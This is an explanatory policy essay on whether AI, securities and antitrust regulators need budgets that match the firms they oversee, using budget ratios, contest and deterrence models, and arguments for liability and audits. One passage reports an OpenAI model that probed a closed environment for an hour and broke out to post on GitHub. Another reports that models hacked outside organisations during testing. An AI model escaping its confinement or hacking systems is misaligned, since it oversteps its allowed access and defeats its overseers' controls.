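# Whether effective technical oversight requires resource parity with the regulated firms

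## What oversight consists of and how far regulators are outspent

Technical oversight is the part of regulation that depends on understanding how a product or business works, such as checking whether a bank's trading records are consistent, whether a car protects its passengers, or whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can help someone break into a power grid. Governments give this work to specialised bodies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises securities markets, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. These bodies nearly always have less money, fewer specialists and less computing power than the companies they oversee. Companies also know things about their own products and conduct that regulators do not, which is called information asymmetry.

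Some argue that a regulator with a small fraction of the firms' resources cannot keep pace, because it can neither hire people who understand the product nor repeat the firms' own tests. Others argue that legal powers can substitute for much of the money. A legislature can give the regulator a right to see records and models, require firms to report specified facts, and make them pay for the harm they cause, and none of this obviously requires a budget on the firms' scale. The importance of the resource gap may differ between kinds of regulatory work, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

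### What regulators do

Oversight consists of six main regulatory functions, though few bodies carry out all of them. One is writing rules. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national car safety standards. In Europe, independent experts wrote a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

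Rules often require firms to report certain facts, and someone then has to check the reports. The AI Office began this work on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, when it sent AI developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. US antitrust agencies have done the same job for much longer. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must file information with both the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The division has 30 days to decide whether a filing deserves a closer look, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Checking also includes catching false reports. In December 2025 a court approved a settlement requiring Amedisys, a home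 health company, to pay $1.1 million for falsely certifying that it had answered the division's document requests in full.

An examination is a routine review of a firm's books, systems and procedures that doesn't depend on evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC requested $468.5 million for its Division of Examinations for fiscal year 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). Jessica Magee, a defence attorney at Holland & Knight, said that there are already more registered firms than the available staff can cover, and that newly registered investment advisers could wait longer for a first examination.

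Testing products is the most technical of the six. The highway safety agency, for example, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the data (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The counterpart for AI is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates leading models before and after their release. The EU's AI Office can now compel a developer to give it access to a model for evaluation, through a programming interface or even the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

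Regulators also investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said that its own had broken into three organisations during testing. McNeil (2026) reported both disclosures in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, along with the tools Brussels has for such cases, which include interviews with company staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Investigations can be very large. The Department of Justice writes that a typical antitrust investigation involves millions of records.

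Going to court is the last step and often the most expensive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that costly lawsuits were a reason for a larger budget. Since April 2022 the Antitrust Division has tried ten complex merger or civil conduct cases. The AI Office has an easier path, at least at the start, because the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, without first going to court.

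The AI bodies differ a good deal in which of these jobs they do. UK AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, tests models and gives advice but does not issue fines. The US government's AI testing centre works with companies that volunteer their models. Only the AI Office can demand documents, order a developer to withdraw a model and impose a penalty. Their budgets are therefore not fully comparable.

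### Four kinds of parity

Resource parity means that a regulator has money, staff or computing power on the same scale as the firms it oversees. In practice people use the idea for at least four different comparisons:

- total budget, the regulator's yearly funds against the firm's yearly revenue or spending
- the budget for one case or one model, meaning what each side spends on a single lawsuit, investigation or test
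- pay per expert, what each side can offer the same lawyer, economist or machine-learning researcher
- computing power, which matters most where the regulator has to run the product in order to test it

A regulator with a far smaller total budget than the firm it oversees can still put up a comparable effort in a single case. Congress gave the Antitrust Division $245 million for fiscal year 2026, with 776 positions, 434 of them for attorneys, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in that much money in a few hours. The division nonetheless took Google through a ten-week trial over its monopoly in internet search and won. If, for illustration, the division assigned a tenth of its attorneys to such a trial, it would have a team of 43. Google could afford a far bigger team, but the judge would still hear only one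 witness at a time.

Concentrating attorneys on one big case leaves fewer for the others. In early 2026, besides its two Google cases, the division was litigating five other civil conduct cases and running about 180 criminal investigations. A small agency can therefore achieve parity in only a few cases at once. How many depends on its total budget, so parity in a single case and parity in total budget are separate but connected.

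Pay per expert doesn't closely follow either of them. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* asks for $282.2 million for 1,183 full-time positions, or about $239,000 each. That is a respectable sum for a government lawyer or economist, but competition is much stiffer for researchers who could work at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The policy scholar Kevin Frazier noted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that fewer than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government. Public bodies also compete with each other for those few. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

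A modest budget can be an even poorer guide to a testing body's computing power, which may be substantial if its government already owns the hardware. UK AISI receives £66 million per financial year, but it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing facilities, over twenty times its annual funding. The institute doesn't own these machines and shares them with other researchers, so the £1.5 billion figure overstates the computing power it can actually use.

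### The current sums

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked Congress for $2.149 billion for fiscal year 2026, enough for about 4,100 full-time staff, and described the amount as flat on the previous two years (Atkins, 2025). JPMorgan Chase, one of the many firms the SEC supervises, has a technology budget of about $19.8 billion for 2026, according to its chief operating officer (Piepszak, 2026, *Letter to Shareholders*). The SEC's request would cover that budget for about 40 days. Most of the bank's technology spending goes on running the bank and has nothing to do with the SEC, but it indicates the size of the systems an examiner would have to understand.

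The SEC is also shrinking. About 18 per cent of its employees left during fiscal year 2025, most of them with a voluntary departure incentive, according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Holland & Knight put the SEC's budget request for fiscal year 2027 at $1.9 billion, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) gave $2.08 billion. The lower figure is most likely the new money the agency wants from Congress and the higher one its total planned spending, since Bloomberg Law compared that figure with actual spending of $2.2 billion in 2025.

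The Antitrust Division's $245 million and the FTC's $383.6 million total $628.6 million for fiscal year 2026, and merging companies' fees fund part of this. Only about half of the FTC's money goes to competition, and the rest goes to consumer protection. By comparison, Christoph calculates that a fine of 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, which implies annual turnover of more than €300 billion.

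The budget of the EU AI Office is harder to establish than its headcount. Transformer gave €46.5 million, a 2025 figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations. Staff figures vary with the method of counting. The European Commission describes an office of six units, one of which promotes excellence in AI and robotics, so much of the staff does no enforcement. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Politis reported 71 people across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

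If the Commission fills those posts, the two units will have about 110 people. Pour Demain, another think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Commission also has outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

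The table compares these sums and gives the resource ratio, which is the regulator's resources divided by the firm's. For the three AI bodies, the firm is Anthropic, a frontier developer whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. The quarterly figure comes from a securities filing reported in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Conversions use the exchange rates in Transformer's article, about $1.35 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro.

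| Regulator or testing body | Yearly funds | Firm for comparison | Firm's yearly sum | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | $2.149 billion (request, fiscal 2026) | JPMorgan Chase | $19.8 billion (technology budget only) | about 1 to 9 |
| Antitrust Division and FTC | $628.6 million (fiscal 2026) | Alphabet | over €300 billion (turnover) | below 1 to 560 |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million | Anthropic | $68 billion (revenue, yearly rate) | 1 to 6,800 |
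| UK AISI | £66 million | Anthropic | $68 billion | about 1 to 760 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (2025 estimate) | Anthropic | $68 billion | about 1 to 1,200 |

The rows measure different things, and the SEC's gap looks relatively small partly because the bank's figure covers only technology. Each row also compares a public body with a single company, although all five bodies deal with many. Even so, the AI bodies and the antitrust agencies are so far from matching the companies' total budgets that no plausible increase would bring them close.

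### The American centre and its disputed budget

CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, has the smallest budget in the table. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For fiscal year 2026 Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News reports the same figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

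Axios reports a different figure, an "operational budget" of $15 million. It credits this to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that believes the centre needs $84 million a year. Axios does not break the sum down. If it includes money from the centre's parent agency on top of what Congress set aside for the centre by name, as it may, both figures would be correct. The $10 million figure is safer to use because it is the amount in the appropriation.

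On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the responsibilities the bill gives the centre. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". A second amendment, to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, was also withdrawn for the same reason. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to help get the number right before the bill moved further.

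Nobody in this exchange argued for parity. Both $20 million and $100 million are tiny compared with what any frontier developer spends. The members were trying to estimate the centre's threshold capacity, meaning the fixed amount of skill, staff and equipment it needs to do its job, however much the companies spend. This was difficult because no one had yet worked out what that job costs.

### One ratio worked out

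Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $7.7 million of revenue an hour over the quarter's 2,208 hours. CAISI's yearly $10 million therefore equals about 78 minutes of one company's revenue, or just under two hours if the $15 million figure is used. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would equal 2.6 hours and the $100 million in the amendment 13 hours, compared with 11.6 hours for UK AISI's present budget.

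Revenue is a good enough stand-in for spending here, because Anthropic's operating costs were slightly higher than its revenue, leaving an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. The calculation does not account for how much of the spending produces anything CAISSI would need to check. Much of it pays for answering customers' requests, and a model that serves ten times as many customers does not need ten times as many tests before its release.

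The ratio also changes quickly. In the same quarter a year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, or about $630,000 an hour, so $10 million would have equalled almost 16 hours of revenue. Congress would have had to raise the centre's budget twelvefold in one year to keep the ratio constant.

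## The case that outspent regulators fall behind

Many people who have worked in or around regulatory agencies believe the resource gap itself makes oversight fail, though few of them ask for full parity. They argue that a regulator outspent by ten or a hundred to one loses cases it could have won, avoids others, and understands new products too late to act on them.

### Who holds this view

In September 2022 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told a Senate subcommittee about the agency's monopoly lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook. "We're outgunned at least one to ten is what we calculated", she said, according to the transcript in *Kanter and FTC Chair Khan also underscored the need for additional enforcement*, from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Khan didn't give a unit, but she was probably counting people rather than dollars, because Klobuchar had just said that four big technology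 companies had at least 2,700 lawyers and lobbyists.

Jonathan Kanter, who then ran the Antitrust Division, testified at the same hearing that his division faced "some of the best-resourced companies in history" yet ended fiscal year 2021 with 352 fewer employees than in 1979 (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter of the Antitrust Division Testifies*). The Tech Oversight Project (2022), a campaign group, put the fall at about a third, from around 1,000 employees to around 650. According to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2022), the agency's staff was about two-thirds of its 1980 level, while the country's economic output had grown sixfold.

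Both officials were asking Congress for money, and the late 1970s were a high point of antitrust enforcement, so most later years would look weak by comparison. Staff numbers can also move differently from budgets. In *Antitrust Enforcers Must Have More Funding*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Barnett (2023) calculated that the two agencies would need almost $1 billion a year to regain their 1979 share of the economy, against the $655 million they received in 2023. He called this a fall in real terms, but his figures imply that prices rose about fourfold from 1979 to 2021, while the agencies' combined budget rose more than sixfold by 2023. The agencies therefore had more purchasing power than in 1979 but fewer people. That fits the complaint that each case now costs much more, although higher salaries could also explain it.

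Fewer people make this argument about finance, and most of them work outside the agencies. Powell (2024) reports in *Groups press CFTC on risks of AI in financial markets* that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the US derivatives regulator to meet the risks of AI with "ample expertise and resources". Trade associations replied that markets had used AI for some time and asked for restraint. The SEC's chairman, as noted above, asked for a flat budget.

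In AI, the complaint has centred on the European Commission's AI Office. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the office "massively understaffed", with around 85 people, and wanted over 200 by the following year (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). In 2025 Transformer reported that the office still had no head for its safety unit. In May 2026 Voss and four colleagues from other party groups wrote to the Commission again, warning that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). The same month, Christoph judged the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and added that even fewer independent experts were qualified to assess frontier models.

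The Commission has since expanded the office, adding a team of 38 people in late July, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) asked Congress to create an expert agency for technology. They argue that the US government keeps stretching laws written for other industries and that each improvisation makes the next one harder.

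### How the gap does its damage

A rich defendant can raise the cost of a case for the agency that brings it. If the FTC sues a company and asks for internal emails, the company can dispute the request, then the timetable, then the methods of the agency's economist, and the agency's lawyers have to answer every objection. Michael Kades, a trial lawyer at the FTC for 11 years, described the tactic in Big Technology's *‘It’s Ridiculous.’ Underfunded FTC and DOJ Can’t Keep Fighting the Tech Giants*, from about 2020. He said Facebook could raise every issue it liked, and "they don't have to win even half of those". Its purpose would be to use up the agency's time. Justin Brookman, a former FTC policy director, recalled a privacy group of perhaps 50 people in which two lawsuits took up most of everyone's time.

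The company pays for these fights too, but it may have billions at stake. Barnett writes that economists in private antitrust cases may charge millions or even tens of millions of dollars. They have to define the market, estimate what prices would have been without the offence and rebut the company's justifications. The FTC complained to the Senate about "scorched-earth tactics" by wealthy parties, and the Antitrust Division told Congress in 2023 that its opponents had "nearly unlimited defense budgets". These are one side's descriptions, and Kades was talking about what Facebook could do. Judges can also curb such tactics by limiting documents, motions and trial days.

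Companies also hire the regulator's experts, who take their knowledge of how the agency works with them. Big Technology named five officials who went to Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Google or Twitter between 2017 and 2020, among them Kate Patchen, an antitrust chief at the Department of Justice who went directly to Facebook. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said that former colleagues now advising technology companies knew the agency's current cases in detail and could tell clients when to push hard. Five departures are few for agencies with well over 1,500 staff between them, but one senior trial lawyer can matter a great deal to a case.

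AI bodies recruit from a smaller pool and face a far wider pay gap. Recruiting from industry can also cause political trouble. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the American testing centre, because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and money would not have solved either problem.

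The company also knows more than the regulator and can choose what to show. A regulator can ask only for documents and tests that it knows or suspects exist. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident "from a corporate blog". The Next Web also reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had meanwhile offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

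Both episodes happened before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, so they are better evidence that regulators need legal powers than that they need larger budgets. The FTC's experience also supports the case for legal powers. The agency doesn't learn of mergers too small for the filing requirement, but when it used its power to compel answers, it found that the five largest technology companies had bought start-ups, patents and whole teams of engineers largely without its knowledge.

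Even a regulator that sees everything needs time to understand it, and by then the company may have changed the product. Work on the EU's AI Act began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the powers over general-purpose models took effect almost four years later. Developers can also fail to anticipate what their own models will do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long tasks had got around its safeguards in ways that the company's tests had not covered. Kahn describes how the model, instructed to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub but confined to a closed environment, spent an hour looking for weaknesses and then broke out to post it. Although OpenAI had complete access to the model, it had to stop using it and design new safeguards.

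Extra staff can only partly solve this. Suppose a team needs six months to learn a new kind of model and build tests for it, and developers release a new kind every three months. One team could cover every other release and two teams could cover them all, but each team would still finish six months after the release it studied, when two newer kinds would be out. The regulator's budget has to grow with the pace of releases, regardless of how much the developers earn, and the delay remains unless a larger team can divide the work and finish sooner.

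Finally, being outspent affects which cases a regulator brings. An agency that expects a long, exhausting fight may bring fewer cases and prefer those it is sure to win. When Congress considered cutting the FTC's budget in 2024, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter said the agency would probably drop some cases that needed expert witnesses. She warned, "Some illegal deals and conduct would proceed unchallenged" (Axios, 2024). Cases that need experts are usually the most technical, so such cuts most affect the work the agency finds most difficult.

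Lawmakers can also respond to an agency's defeats by cutting its budget, leaving it less money for the next difficult case. Kelley Drye's *Why are you losing so much?* reported that a House committee voted in July 2023 to cut the FTC's budget by 25 per cent after a run of defeats under Khan. At a hearing that month, one Republican criticised Khan's long-held view that pursuing losing cases was necessary, according to *Five Takeaways from Lina Khan's House Judiciary Testimony*, published by Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office. Companies that expect only easy cases and modest fines have less reason to obey the law. Brad Bennett, once head of enforcement at FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers, said that some large firms found an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying.

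Khan and Kanter's own record counts against this part of the argument. With fewer staff than in 1979, Kanter's division had seven civil lawsuits pending, the most in decades, and was about to try more merger cases than in any year on record. The FTC had sued to block six mergers that year. Leaders can evidently choose to enforce ambitiously on a small budget, though critics thought Khan and Kanter had chosen badly. At the 2022 hearing, Senator Mike Lee accused Khan of being willing to "sacrifice actual enforcement for flashy headlines", according to Competition Policy International.

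### A simple contest model

A small model puts numbers on the disadvantage in court. Let *r* be what the regulator spends on a case and *f* what the firm spends, and suppose the regulator's chance of winning is

r / (r + f)

Economists call this a Tullock contest. It works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. If Khan's ratio applied to money, *r* would be 1 and *f* would be 10, and the FTC's chance of winning would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Doubling the agency's spending would raise that chance to 2/12, or about 17 per cent. Equal spending would give 50 per cent.

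In most US lawsuits the agency has to prove its case. A legislature can move that burden onto the firm, as it does for new medicines, which a company must show to be safe and effective before selling them. The model can represent this by letting each of the regulator's dollars buy *b* tickets, so that the regulator's chance of winning becomes br / (br + f). If *b* is 10, a regulator outspent ten to one has even odds.

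However, the firm can respond by spending more. If defeat would cost it *V*, it will choose *f* to minimize its spending plus its expected loss. It therefore spends √(Vbr) − br, and the regulator's chance of winning becomes √(br/V). With no change in the burden of proof, the firm spends ten times as much as the regulator when it stands to lose 121 times the regulator's spending. For example, a firm that stood to lose $1.21 billion would spend $100 million against an agency's $10 million. The table starts from that case and counts spending in units of *r*.

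| Tickets per regulator dollar (*b*) | Regulator's chance if the firm still spends 10 | What the firm would now choose to spend | Regulator's chance after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 13.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 19.6 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 24.8 | 29% |

Moving the burden of proof helps much less once the firm reacts, but it still triples the regulator's chance of winning and more than doubles the firm's legal bill. Because *b* and *r* are multiplied together, doubling the legal weight of the regulator's evidence improves its chances as much as doubling its budget, at no cost to the taxpayer. The firm's total wealth isn't in the formula. Alphabet could afford to spend billions on a lawsuit, but it has no reason to spend more than it could lose in the case.

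The model's weakest point is its assumption that every extra dollar keeps helping. A trial has a limited number of days, and after a side has hired good lawyers and every useful expert, more money adds little. Raising both sides' spending to a power smaller than one accounts for this. With square roots, a regulator outspent ten to one wins 24 per cent of the time, and with fourth roots 36 per cent. The model is also wrong about very small budgets. It gives an agency with one dollar against ten the same chance as one with $10 million against $100 million, although the first could not file the case. A regulator below its threshold capacity has no chance of winning, and once it is well above that threshold, the spending ratio matters less and less.

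It also leaves out the facts of the case. A former FTC official told Big Technology that agency lawyers will put together a case when the conduct is "really egregious", and strong evidence of such conduct works like a high *b*. An agency that chooses to sue only when it has strong evidence may win most of its cases even if it is badly outspent. Single results therefore prove little, whether the FTC's trial loss to Meta in 2025 or the Antitrust Division's win against Google over internet search.

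### What the view predicts

If outspent regulators fall behind, then in cases of similar strength they should win less often against companies that outspend them more. They should also bring fewer cases against those companies, so a high success rate is reassuring only if the agency still takes on difficult opponents. When regulators miss a serious fraud, investigators should find that the regulators lacked the staff, skill or money to uncover it. The SEC's failure to stop Bernard Madoff's investment fraud would then be the result of such shortages rather than of inattention or poor judgement.

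Extra money should also help a regulator most when the firm outspends it by the widest margin. In the basic model, with the firm's spending fixed at 10, raising the regulator's spending from 1 to 2 adds almost 8 percentage points to its chance of winning, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 2. Studies of enforcement budgets should therefore find large marginal returns at badly outspent agencies.

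For AI, this view implies that the cost of a useful evaluation rises with what developers spend on their models, and that rights of access achieve little if a regulator has too few staff to use them. If a competent evaluation instead costs roughly the same however much the developer spends, a regulator needs enough money to carry out competent evaluations, and the ratio of its resources to the developer's matters much less for that work.

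## The case that access, disclosure and liability can replace matching budgets

A small regulator with the right legal powers may be able to control firms that outspend it a thousand to one. Few of the people whose work supports this view discuss resource parity by name. The economists studied how a state could enforce its laws most cheaply, and many of the AI policy writers doubt that an agency will understand the technology as well as its developers do.

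### Supporters in economics and AI policy

The economic argument goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who proposed in 1789 that a penalty should increase as the chance of imposing it falls. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) gave the idea its modern mathematical form. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveyed the large literature that followed.

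The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for liability in AI policy. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers will look for the best precautions themselves if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. He was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who gave lawsuits a useful but secondary role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and would choose administrative regulation if they could have only one.

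The idea has political backing too. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them. He proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue, and likened this to crowdsourcing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a witness at the hearing, replied that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complained that the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks were using liability as an argument against regulation, and noted that Hawley now wants both liability and regulation.

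Other writers want developers to pay private experts to check them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on a model by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes that governments license private regulators, audit their results and require companies to buy their services. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply a version of this to the largest AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also favour private auditors, partly because governments would then not have to supply all the technical expertise.

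### Evidence from the firm's own files

A regulator that had to discover everything for itself would need more investigators as the industry grew. A disclosure duty moves much of that work to the firm. The legislature requires the firm to test its product, keep records and report the results, and the regulator or an outside expert then checks the report. If the report is false or missing, the regulator can penalise the firm without proving that the product hurt anyone. The Amedisys settlement described earlier concerned a false certification, which is an offence whether or not the merger was harmful.

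Strict liability can also reduce what the state has to know. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to have it taken to a waste site. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the damage however careful it was, so the state needs to measure only the damage. Under a fault-based rule, the state also has to work out what a responsible firm would have done, which requires knowing what it would have cost to take the pollutant to the waste site.

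Weil applies this to AI. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model, because the developer would make that judgement and pay if the model caused harm. This is the most direct answer to the complaint that regulators lack expertise. Weil adds that a jury sees how a system failed, while an agency writing rules has to predict failures. The court would still have to put a figure on the harm, which is easier for a damaged computer network than for a risk that never materialised.

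### The cost of checking

Checking a claim often takes much less work than producing it. If a firm files 10,000 records and has falsified 1 per cent of them, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspector would need about the same 300 records if the firm had filed 10 million and falsified them at the same rate. The inspector's work therefore hardly changes as the firm's grows with the number of records.

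Sampling works only if the inspector can draw from the complete set of records and recognise a false one. It is also unlikely to catch a single false record in a large set. If a firm had falsified one of its 10 million records, a sample of 300 would have about one chance in 33,000 of including it.

Financial audits are the usual model for extending this approach to AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. They want auditors to have similar access to a developer's models, training processes and staff. But they also describe difficulties that the sampling example leaves out. Interpreting the material takes expert judgement, and a developer may change its systems so quickly that an audit becomes misleading within days or weeks. The two most demanding of their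 four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, so for now it is much easier to check an honest developer than a dishonest one.

The claim that checking is cheap also depends on knowing what a convincing check would look like. Hadfield, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), says she wants to license private verifiers, rather than only fund the government's testing centre, because the necessary tests "don't exist yet". Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a frontier model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Inventing such tests is research and may be expensive, but running them could still cost far less than training the model.

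Hadfield also complains that tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and "a rounding error" into overseeing it. She expects mandatory verification to change that ratio. Her proposal would spare the public budget by making developers pay. Because total spending on oversight could still grow with the industry, the proposal is closer to the demand for parity than it first appears.

Having developers pay could weaken verification. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the current bills would generally let developers choose the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would have a public-interest body supervise the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. That body would need staff who could recognise a poor audit, though probably far fewer than it would need to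 do all the audits itself.

### Large penalties for rare detection

Penalties can make up for infrequent inspection. Let *g* be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the regulator catches it and makes it pay, and *f* the penalty. A firm that cares only about its average result complies when

p × f > g

The penalty therefore has to exceed g / p. The regulator's budget matters only through *p*.

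Suppose a firm would save $100 million by skipping a required safety measure. If the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter the firm, but at a 20 per cent chance $500 million is enough. The table also gives the slightly lower penalty needed if a firm that gets caught has to hand back the $100 million.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if the firm also hands back its gain |
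|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $500 million | $400 million |

The regulator would probably have to spend more than four times as much to raise the chance of detection from 5 to 20 per cent, since it would find the easiest cases first. But a legislature can raise the maximum penalty from $500 million to $2 billion without hiring anyone. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state should set fines as high as offenders can pay and spend correspondingly less on detection.

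But they would base the fine on the harm, not the gain. If skipping the measure caused $300 million of damage, the right fine would be $6 billion at a 5 per cent chance of detection and $1.5 billion at 20 per cent. Actual fines have often been far lower. One estimate they cite found that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 per cent of the harm caused, although it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

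The EU's AI Act comes closer to what the formula requires, at least for the largest companies. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2.04 billion for a developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is just enough to deter the violation in the example if the chance of detection is 5 per cent. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, the same percentage gives $30 million, which would not deter a $100 million violation even if detection were certain.

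The formula also shows why a regulator might offer a discount to firms that confess. A firm facing a 5 per cent chance of a $2 billion fine has an expected loss of $100 million. If the regulator reduces the fine to $99 million for firms that report themselves, confessing cuts the firm's expected loss by $1 million, and the regulator saves the cost of the investigation while giving up almost none of the deterrence.

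The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that *p* stays the same when the penalty rises. Polinsky and Shavell mention research suggesting that harsher penalties can make juries less willing to convict and offenders more determined to avoid detection. Higher penalties also give defendants more reason to fight. In the contest model described earlier, an agency spending $10 million on a case where the evidence is evenly balanced would face a firm spending about $131 million to avoid a $2 billion penalty, and would win only about 7 per cent of the time. If the agency had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the violation, the expected penalty would fall from $100 million to about $7 million, and the firm would break the rule.

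Better evidence restores most of the deterrence. If records the firm had to keep made each dollar the agency spent in court a hundred times as effective, the agency would win about 71 per cent of such cases, and the firm's expected penalty and legal bill would total about $91 million. Large penalties are therefore most useful against violations that are easy to prove, such as a missing report or a refusal to let inspectors in, and disclosure duties create more violations of that kind.

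Firms may also care more about the likelihood of a penalty than about its size. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. If firms respond the same way, halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty would weaken deterrence. The studies covered crimes such as robbery and burglary, so their findings may not apply well to large companies. Still, a manager who expects to leave within a few years could easily ignore a 5 per cent risk of a distant fine.

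Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate enforcement costs that rise with the number of offenders from fixed costs. The optimal fine increases to cover the first kind, such as the cost of prosecuting a case, but fixed costs don't directly affect it. Threshold capacity is mostly a fixed cost, so the public still has to pay for it even if large penalties let the regulator inspect rarely.

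### Victims, insurers and whistleblowers

Lawsuits bring in information that the state would otherwise have to find. Victims often know who harmed them, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to sue. Polinsky and Shavell think this explains why private parties bring most contract and accident cases. They favour public enforcement where victims can't easily identify the offender, because bounties could lead many private investigators to chase the same offender, and because governments usually don't want private parties to use force.

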